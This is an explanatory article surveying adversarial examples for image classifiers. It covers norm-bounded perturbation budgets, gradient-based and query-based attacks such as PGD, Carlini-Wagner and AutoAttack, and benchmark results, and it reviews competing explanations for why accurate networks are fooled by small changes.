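# Adversarial robustness to norm-bounded perturbations and to adaptive attacks

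## What is a norm-bounded adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows a picture of a pig with faint noise added. A person still sees a pig, but the network now classifies it as an airliner. An adversarial example is norm-bounded when the size of the alteration, measured by a rule called a norm, stays below a stated limit.

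### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. By convention, each value runs from 0 to 1. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a probability for every label, then returns the label with the highest probability.

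The probabilities depend on the network's weights, a large set of numbers that training sets. Training uses a loss, a single number that is large when the network does badly on an example. The loss is commonly minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. Training keeps the examples fixed and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights that lower the average loss.

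As Mądry and colleagues describe it, an attacker instead holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. To choose the change, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry for each input value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value alone increases. If the entry for a pixel is 2, brightening the pixel by 0.01 adds roughly 0.02 to the loss; if the entry is −2, darkening it by 0.01 does the same. Training already computes gradients with respect to the weights by working backwards through the network, and carrying that calculation one step further gives the gradient with respect to the input. Anyone who has the weights can therefore compute it with little computation.

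### Four ways to measure a change

Take a picture of three grey pixels with the values (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), and suppose that an attacker turns it into (0.53, 0.20, 0.86). The change is (0.03, 0, −0.04). Its size depends on the norm:

| Norm | Rule | Size of this change |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values that differ | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 |
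| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.04 |

L1, L2 and L-infinity belong to one family, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) write as ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives L1 or L2, and L-infinity is the limit as p grows. L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change does not double the count of altered values, but it is still called one.

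The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker can make. Under an L0 limit, the attacker can change only a few pixels but can turn them from black to white. An L-infinity limit allows changes to every pixel, as long as each change is small. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and the set of all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is called the norm ball.

### The discovery in 2013

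Spammers were fooling classifiers years before anyone spoke of norm balls. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research to 2004, when two groups showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. A more general method followed in 2013, when, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025), two teams independently thought of using gradients to search for the change.

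In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Adding keywords to a PDF is easy, but removing them tends to corrupt the file, so the attack only added keywords, up to a set number (an L1 limit). When the attackers had full knowledge of a linear classifier, adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past it. They also altered a handwritten "3" until a classifier read it as a "7", though the altered digit looked only slightly like a 7.

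The other team worked on deep networks and gave the phenomenon its name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest L2 change that would make a network give a picture a label chosen in advance. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was close to the original and hard to tell apart from it. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labeled all of their best-known examples "ostrich", and the average distortion in these was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale.

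Random noise has much less effect than changes computed for a specific network. One of their small networks misread only 1.54% of the handwritten digits in its test set. Computed changes averaging 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the digits. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size, so a test that only adds random noise to the inputs will miss the problem almost entirely.

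### Why researchers settled on a norm ball

Judging whether a model has misclassified an altered picture requires knowing that picture's correct label. An evaluation can produce thousands of altered pictures, and asking people to relabel each one would be slow and open to dispute. Restricting changes to a norm ball avoids relabeling if changes that are small under the chosen measure leave the true class unchanged, an assumption that *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes explicit. Every picture in the ball then keeps the original label. Checking whether an attacker stayed inside the ball only requires subtracting one picture from the other and measuring the difference, so two laboratories that check the same pair must agree.

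Carlini and colleagues add that nobody can falsify the claim that a model resists "small changes" unless it specifies a norm and a maximum size for the change.

The norm ball is a proxy for the kind of similarity people care about. Carlini and Wagner concede that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity". For example, slightly rotating a picture of a pig can change a great many pixel values, but the picture still shows a pig. A model that withstands tiny changes may still fail under the less restricted changes a real attacker could make. Carlini and colleagues defend testing with tiny changes by arguing that a model that breaks under them will almost certainly break under those too.

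### The standard datasets and budgets

Most experiments use one of two datasets of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and airplanes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has millions of images, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its standard task has 1,000 classes, and at the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, each picture is a list of 150,528 numbers.

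The usual budgets are those of the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which ranks defences on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2, and on ImageNet with 4/255 in L-infinity. These values came from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same for every image within the budget. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), 8/255 is still the most common setting for CIFAR-10. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that this budget is unrealistically strong because simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images.

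The denominator is 255 because computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means a change of up to eight steps up or down. A pixel with a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each in its own direction.

The two CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, each allow changes that the other forbids. Moving every value by 8/255 gives a change with an L2 length of (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker with the L2 budget can instead move a single colour value by half its range, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. A robustness figure is therefore close to meaningless without its norm and budget.

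### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. For n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and a classifier f,

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ],

where the bracket equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum makes this a worst case: a single bad δ anywhere in the ball costs the model the whole picture. No change at all (δ = 0) is also in the ball, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. It can fall a long way short. Salvatore and colleagues report a conventionally trained network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0%.

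Computing the minimum exactly is infeasible for all but small networks. With eight steps allowed in each direction, a colour value has up to 17 settings, so the ball around one CIFAR-10 picture holds up to 17^3072 pictures, or about 10^3780. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method does it in polynomial time. Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

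So evaluators attack instead, and an attack yields a one-sided answer. Suppose that a model classifies 90 of 100 test pictures correctly and that an attack finds adversarial examples for 40 of those 90. The 40 are settled, because the altered pictures exist and anyone can run them through the model. The other 50 are not. Perhaps their norm balls contain no adversarial example, or perhaps the attack searched badly. The evaluator may conclude that robust accuracy is at most 50%, and a better attack tomorrow can only push the figure down. (The 0% that Salvatore and colleagues report needs no such caution, since an upper estimate of zero leaves nothing to lose.)

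A proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. If it shows that no perturbation in the ball changes the model's correct answer on 30 of the pictures, robust accuracy is at least 30%. The true figure is then between 30% and 50%, with 20 pictures that neither the attack nor the proof has decided. Croce and colleagues found that the lower bounds are often far too pessimistic, especially for models whose training did not take the proof into account, and they rank models by the upper bounds.

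### The threat model

The budget limits what an attacker may change. A full threat model also specifies the attacker's goals and knowledge, and Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence. It applies to both the defence and any attack meant to refute it. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes up to 1.5, an adversarial example with an L-infinity size of 0.1 may be instructive, but it refutes the claim only if its L2 size is also within 1.5. Researchers devised this kind of threat model for small image classifiers, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) also specifies goals, knowledge and a norm budget for models that take both images and text.

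An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label chosen beforehand. Untargeted attacks are easier, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Robust accuracy, as defined above, measures resistance to untargeted attacks. In some applications, errors in one direction matter much more than errors in the other. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries mostly about malicious files that pass as harmless.

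A white-box attack has full access to the model's weights and code, while a black-box attack can only query the model or work on a substitute. Substitutes are useful because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network also fooled a fair share of separately trained networks. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute PDF classifier on just 100 files, labelled with the target's answers, and evaded the target only slightly less often than with full knowledge. They did know the target's feature set and classifier type, and NIST calls such intermediate cases "gray-box".

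Evaluators normally assume the white-box case, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. This assumption also covers weaker attackers, because a model that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands every black-box attack within it, though the converse does not hold.

An evaluator with full access to a model's weights can still run a fixed attack, which is one chosen without regard to the defence under test, typically a published program with its default settings. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence after studying it. Both kinds give upper estimates of robust accuracy, but a fixed attack's default settings come from experience with older defences, so it may fail against a new one even when adversarial examples exist. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues judged tests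 against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) described adaptive attacks as the de facto standard in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

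## How does an attacker find one?

An attacker cannot try every picture in the norm ball, but a few lines of algebra give the worst perturbation for a linear classifier. Most attacks on neural networks repeat that algebra many times.

### The worst change to a linear score

A linear classifier multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, sums the products and adds a constant b. Suppose that it returns "cat" when the score w·x + b is above zero and "dog" otherwise. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ = Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ, whatever the picture shows. An L-infinity budget lets each δᵢ range from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The term wᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, and it then equals ε|wᵢ|. The best perturbation and its effect are therefore

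δ = ε · sign(w), with a shift of ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁.

Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input values. If a linear classifier gives each one a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, then ‖w‖₁ is 30.72, and the usual budget of 8/255 lets an attacker lower the score by about 0.96. That is enough to change the label of a picture with a score of 0.9 from "cat" to "dog".

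If each sign is instead chosen at random, every input still contributes about 0.0003, but the contributions mostly cancel. The total shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂ = (8/255) × 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.017. The computed perturbation changes each input by the same amount but moves the score 55 times as far as that standard deviation. The factor of 55 is √3072, so the advantage of computing the signs grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

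The best δ depends on the norm. Under an L2 budget it points along w and shifts the score by ε‖w‖₂, which is about 0.28 in this example for a budget of 0.5. Under an L1 budget the attacker changes only the inputs with the largest weights. For an Lp norm with p between 1 and 2, the size of the best change to input i is proportional to |wᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), so the perturbation becomes more concentrated as p falls towards 1. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tried values of p from 1 to 2 on image classifiers and found that values between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly.

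### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A neural network is not linear, but close to any given picture its loss nearly is. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then for a small δ the loss at x + δ is roughly the loss at x plus g·δ. The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the same algebra gives

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy named this the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They based it on the hypothesis that networks are too linear to resist such changes. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The attacker needs only one gradient. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the attacker then clips any value outside the valid pixel range. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes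 the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step, which makes that label more likely.

Carlini and Wagner point out that the method was designed to be fast, not to find the closest adversarial example. The method also relies on the gradient at the original picture staying accurate up to the edge of the ball. If the loss curves along the way, some of the 3,072 signs will be wrong by the end of the step.

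### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, called the most popular white-box attack of the time. (An attacker climbs the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer that has stuck.) It runs as follows:

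1. Start at the original picture or at a random point in its ball.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and take a step of size η. For L-infinity, step along the sign of the gradient; for L2, along the gradient scaled to unit length.
3. Project the result, which means moving it to the nearest point that lies inside the ball.
4. Clip to the valid pixel range and go back to step 2, until the model errs or the steps run out.

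Projection is simple for the common norms. For L-infinity, it resets any value beyond its limit to that limit, so a red value of 131 with an upper limit of 128 becomes 128. For L2, it scales down the whole perturbation, so if the length is 0.8 and the budget is 0.5, it multiplies every entry by 0.625.

The loss inside the ball can have many peaks, so a climb from one starting point may stop on a low one. Attackers therefore restart from several random points and count the attack as successful if any run fools the model. Adding iterations to a single run can help little. In tests with step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, Croce and Hein found that the loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and runs with those small steps reached no higher a loss.

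Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball, and checks its progress at set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the iterations. It halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size was not halved at that checkpoint. The user sets only the number of iterations.

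### Which loss to climb

PGD tries to increase a chosen quantity, and the obvious choice is cross-entropy, the usual training loss. On some models, this choice makes the attack fail completely for a reason unrelated to robustness.

A network computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. With two labels, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the wrong label's probability times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. If the correct logit leads by 2, the wrong label has a probability of about 0.12, and the gradient is usable. If all the logits are multiplied by 100, the classifier makes the same decisions, but the lead becomes 200 and the wrong label's probability falls to about 10^−87. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that probability to zero, which makes the gradient zero too. PGD then leaves the input unchanged, and the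 evaluator records the model as robust.

Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence that behaved this way. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss brought it down only to 79.67%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective. A more general fix is a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, and they proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

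DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit),

where z_y is the logit of the correct label. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first label correct, the value is −2/4 = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after multiplying everything by 100. The loss turns positive only when the model is wrong. A targeted version of it reduced the same defence to 41.16%.

Across 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness, the choice of loss mattered more than how the steps were tuned. With cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under ordinary PGD, using the setting that succeeded most often, and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%.

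### Looking for the smallest change that works

PGD fixes the budget and asks whether the model breaks within it. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the shortest perturbation that breaks the model at all. Szegedy and colleagues had set up the problem in this form in 2013, and Carlini and Wagner made the search much more effective. For a target label t, their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(largest logit other than t − logit of t, −κ).

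The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive as long as some other label has a higher logit than the target, so the attack can lower the total by raising the target's logit. When κ is 0, the second term stops falling once the target's logit matches the highest of the others, while a larger κ keeps it falling until the target leads by a margin of κ.

The attack's success and the size of its changes both depend on the constant c. In tests on handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but made needlessly large changes. The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest c that works. Clipping pixel values to the valid range can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, so Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each altered pixel value as ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every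 uᵢ, and searched over u.

They compared seven versions of f, and the average distortion differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, which had been a common choice in earlier attacks. Its gradient is tiny at the original picture and grows exponentially on the way to the adversarial one, so no single c works well throughout. The comparison took a lot of computation, with 20 values of c and 10,000 gradient steps for each, or 200,000 steps per picture. In an extreme case on ImageNet, the finished attacks made a network misclassify pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, a change of 1/255.

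A minimum-norm attack also gives more information per run, because one run estimates robust accuracy at every budget, while PGD needs a new run for each. For example, if the attack breaks four pictures with perturbations of length 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, the estimated robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.5 and 25% at a budget of 1.0.

### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who can only query the model could estimate the gradient by slightly changing each input value in turn and observing the output. That takes 3,072 queries per step on CIFAR-10 and about 150,000 on ImageNet. Random search often needs fewer queries. Square Attack, a well-known example, tries a random change to a square patch of the picture and keeps it if the correct label's score falls relative to the other labels. Croce and Hein report that it can compete with white-box attacks, even though it never estimates a gradient.

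Square Attack needs the model's scores. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that the model gets wrong and move it step by step towards the original, undoing any step that makes the label correct.

Transfer avoids most of the queries, because the attacker computes the example on a substitute model. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a defence therefore gives little protection if it only makes its own gradients uninformative. The two models' decision boundaries will not be exactly the same, however, so an example that barely fools one may not fool the other. Carlini and Wagner dealt with this by raising the margin κ. The high-confidence examples they computed on an undefended network also fooled a defended one.

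### AutoAttack, the standard test

By 2020 an evaluator could choose among dozens of attacks, each with settings to tune, and a poor choice made a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with every setting fixed in advance. The defence fails on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds.

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy runs for 100 iterations from one start. It was also the strongest of the attacks on defences that add randomness to the model.
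- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss aims in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores. It catches models whose large logits wipe out the cross-entropy gradient.
- FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the boundary between two labels as flat, steps towards the nearest point on it, and repeats. It uses gradients of the logits, and still works on some models that defeat PGD.
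- Square Attack makes 5,000 queries and catches models whose gradients point nowhere useful.

Results for four of the CIFAR-10 defences show why one attack is not enough. The figures are robust accuracies in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The L-infinity budget was 8/255 for every model except D, which had a nearly identical budget of 0.031.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported by its designers |
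|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| B | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| C | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| D | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The attacks give similar results on model A. On model B, an evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have reported 89% robustness for a model that has none. On model D, FAB fails on every picture, and random search beats every attack that uses gradients. The combined robustness figure for D is lower than the figure for random search alone, because the attacks succeed on different pictures. Of the four attacks, Auto-PGD on DLR has the smallest worst-case gap. It trails the best single attack by at most 12 points on any model, compared with 89 for the cross-entropy version.

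Croce and Hein tested 49 non-random models from recent papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the original, which was obtained using PGD with 180 restarts.

That record largely explains why AutoAttack became the standard. It needs no tuning, it takes about as much compute as the evaluations it replaced, and two laboratories that run it on the same model are measuring the same thing. The RobustBench leaderboard bases its rankings on it. But AutoAttack is a fixed attack, and Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimum test.

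### How good are the attacks?

Papers that propose attacks have the same weakness as papers that propose defences, since the designers choose the comparison. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks in the same way on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per picture. *AttackBench* recorded the smallest perturbation any attack found for each picture, and scored each attack by how close its whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget came to the curve produced by those smallest perturbations. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known result on every picture.

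No attack scored 100%. On CIFAR-10, the leading attacks scored 97.6% for L-infinity but only about 93% for L1 and L2. Nearly all of the top attacks normalise the gradient, so its raw size does not determine the step length, and all of the winners vary their step size.

The same attack could also score very differently in different implementations. For L1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the popular ART library scored about 26%. The ART version made five random starts by default instead of one, and the extra runs used up the allowance of passes. A larger allowance would presumably narrow the gap. On ImageNet under L-infinity, the original code scored only 39.1%, while a reimplementation that used the DLR loss scored 97%. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advise practitioners to audit attack code before relying on it.

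The largest recent gain is in L0 attacks, which minimise the number of altered values. Gradient methods work poorly on this count because it changes in whole steps and has no useful slope. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace it with the smooth sum Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), where σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, while a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. Gradient descent can reduce the sum, but on its own it leaves thousands of tiny changes. After every step, the attack therefore resets all changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the picture fools the model and lowers it otherwise. On the same model, resetting reduced the median number of altered colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture from around 3,000 out of 3,072 to 32.

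The best fast competitor needed 52 changes on that model. A slower attack needed 34, but took 5.3 seconds per picture where σ-zero took 0.4. On one robust ImageNet model, σ-zero cut the median from the fast competitor's 58 values to 23. (Pictures that the model misreads unaltered count as zero changes, which pulls all of these medians down.)

If no single attack is best on every picture, an evaluator can combine several, as AutoAttack does. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026) used an algorithm to choose the combination from seven minimum-norm attacks, with random restarts and targeted variants. Starting with no attacks selected, the algorithm repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack had the greatest expected improvement per pass, until it had allocated 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per picture. The researchers built the ensembles on 17 robust models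 and tested them on 13 others.

Over whole robustness curves, the 12,000-pass ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models for L1, on 12 for L2 and on 10 for L-infinity. At the single perturbation budgets that AutoAttack normally uses, they matched or beat it on all 13 models for L2 but on only five for L-infinity. For L2, they brought robust accuracy 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack did on average, and on one ImageNet model they brought it to 15.5%, compared with AutoAttack's 20.3%. For L-infinity, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. Scionis and colleagues suggest that L-infinity attacks are close to saturation because researchers have worked on that norm the most. Every attack in their pool uses gradients, which is not true of AutoAttack, so the pool cannot fairly test a defence that obscures gradients.

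L1 attacks still miss adversarial examples that lie within their budget. The linear calculation suggests that an L1 attacker should concentrate the budget on a few values, and attacks do tend to do this. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat tested whether this concentration is necessary by keeping the L1 budget and capping the change to any single value. In 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, with none of the models adversarially trained, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. The cap has to be part of the projection at every step, so that the attack can move the excess to other values. Trimming a finished perturbation instead lowered success by up to 88 percentage points.

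In a few cases the cap helped the attack. On one ImageNet model, Auto-PGD found adversarial examples for 63.5% of the pictures without a cap and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search missed adversarial examples that were inside its ball.

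## Why do small perturbations fool accurate models?

Researchers still disagree about why accurate models have adversarial examples (Salvatore et al., March 2026). The main proposed explanations are the near-linearity of neural networks, predictive patterns that people do not notice, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and the enormous range of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class.

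### Many tiny changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that deep networks are so close to linear that tiny changes to the input add up as they do in a linear score. Designers choose near-linear components because they are easier to train. Earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity, together with overfitting.

Small perturbations can fool even a purely linear model, so neither depth nor nonlinearity is necessary for the vulnerability. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The classifier misread 1.6% of the unaltered digits, and 99% of them after a one-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.25. The paper also reports that a deep network's logits changed almost linearly along the attack direction, with the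 wrong label persisting over a wide range. That would help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since an example needs only to move far enough in roughly the right direction. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misread an example made for the deep network, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For a much less linear model, which responds only to inputs near stored templates, the figure was 54.3%.

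Linearity and high dimension alone do not explain why small perturbations fool accurate models. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes a task in which each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is all black (−1) or all white (+1), plus a little pixel noise. A linear classifier can solve this task perfectly under any L-infinity perturbation up to 0.9. The amount an attacker can shift the classifier's score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Tanay and Griffin had already found classes of images for which linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. The linear account is therefore incomplete without a reason why trained models have such small margins on real images.

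Some evidence also counts against describing networks as linear. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and bend at the borders between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the attack direction crosses more borders than a random direction does. Many crossings need not mean much bending, since the slope may change only slightly at each. Salvatore and colleagues raise a fact that is harder to reconcile with linearity. Attacks with many steps beat attacks with one, which would not happen if the loss were linear throughout the ball.

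### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Perhaps training produces fragile models because fragile patterns really do predict the labels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change to each input:

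E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful but non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary images, though an attacker can reverse the feature's correlation with the correct label with a small perturbation. Training for accuracy alone does not penalize a network for using such features.

To test whether they exist in real data, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

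1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training picture a new label, chosen either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to another.
3. Perturb the picture within an L2 budget of 0.5 so that the classifier returns the new label.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed pictures and their new labels.
5. Test it on the original, unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

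| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on an ImageNet subset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the stricter test because it gives every picture that looks like a dog the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would get almost every test picture wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary pictures.

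In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on perturbed inputs, to make a new version of each training picture. They started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the network's last hidden layer responded as it had to the original. Ordinary training on the new pictures produced a network with good accuracy on unperturbed pictures and substantial robustness. When they made the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the same training produced almost no robustness. The training data therefore affect vulnerability even when the training method stays the same.

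The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that a perturbation towards "dog" might add a faint trace of something visibly doglike. To test this, Goh trained a linear model limited to provably robust features. When trained on the random-label data, it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so some of the 63.3% may come from robust features. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, the figure for the ImageNet subset.) When trained on the fixed-rule data, it scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, so Goh's objection does not undermine that result.

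Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still worked on the original test set. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) attributes this result to the same process as in the team's original experiments. A model that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network trained on that label learns the association too.

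The most damaging reply came from Nakkiran, who showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran changed the attack so that it fooled one network while ten others still gave the correct label. Under the usual L-infinity budget, it succeeded on its target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD. Only 0.8% of the attacks transferred to a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. In a repeat of the fixed-rule experiment, a new network trained on images with PGD perturbations classified 23.7% of the test pictures correctly, while one trained on images with the modified perturbations classified only 2.5% correctly.

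Nakkiran showed the same thing in a simpler setting, using black and white pictures. A network trained to 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 training pictures, 10% of them mislabeled, changed its answer on almost every test picture when the picture was perturbed by 0.01. The data contained no fragile pattern to learn, so the fragility came from the network bending its decision boundary around the wrong labels. Stopping training after one pass through the data left the network robust.

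Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features, only to show that some would remain after bugs were fixed. They also pointed out that perturbations without useful features failed to transfer, as their account would suggest. In the original study, the network designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by transferred examples. The feature account therefore explains transfer well, but it does not cover Nakkiran's examples, and it leaves open what most of the fragile patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different source, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

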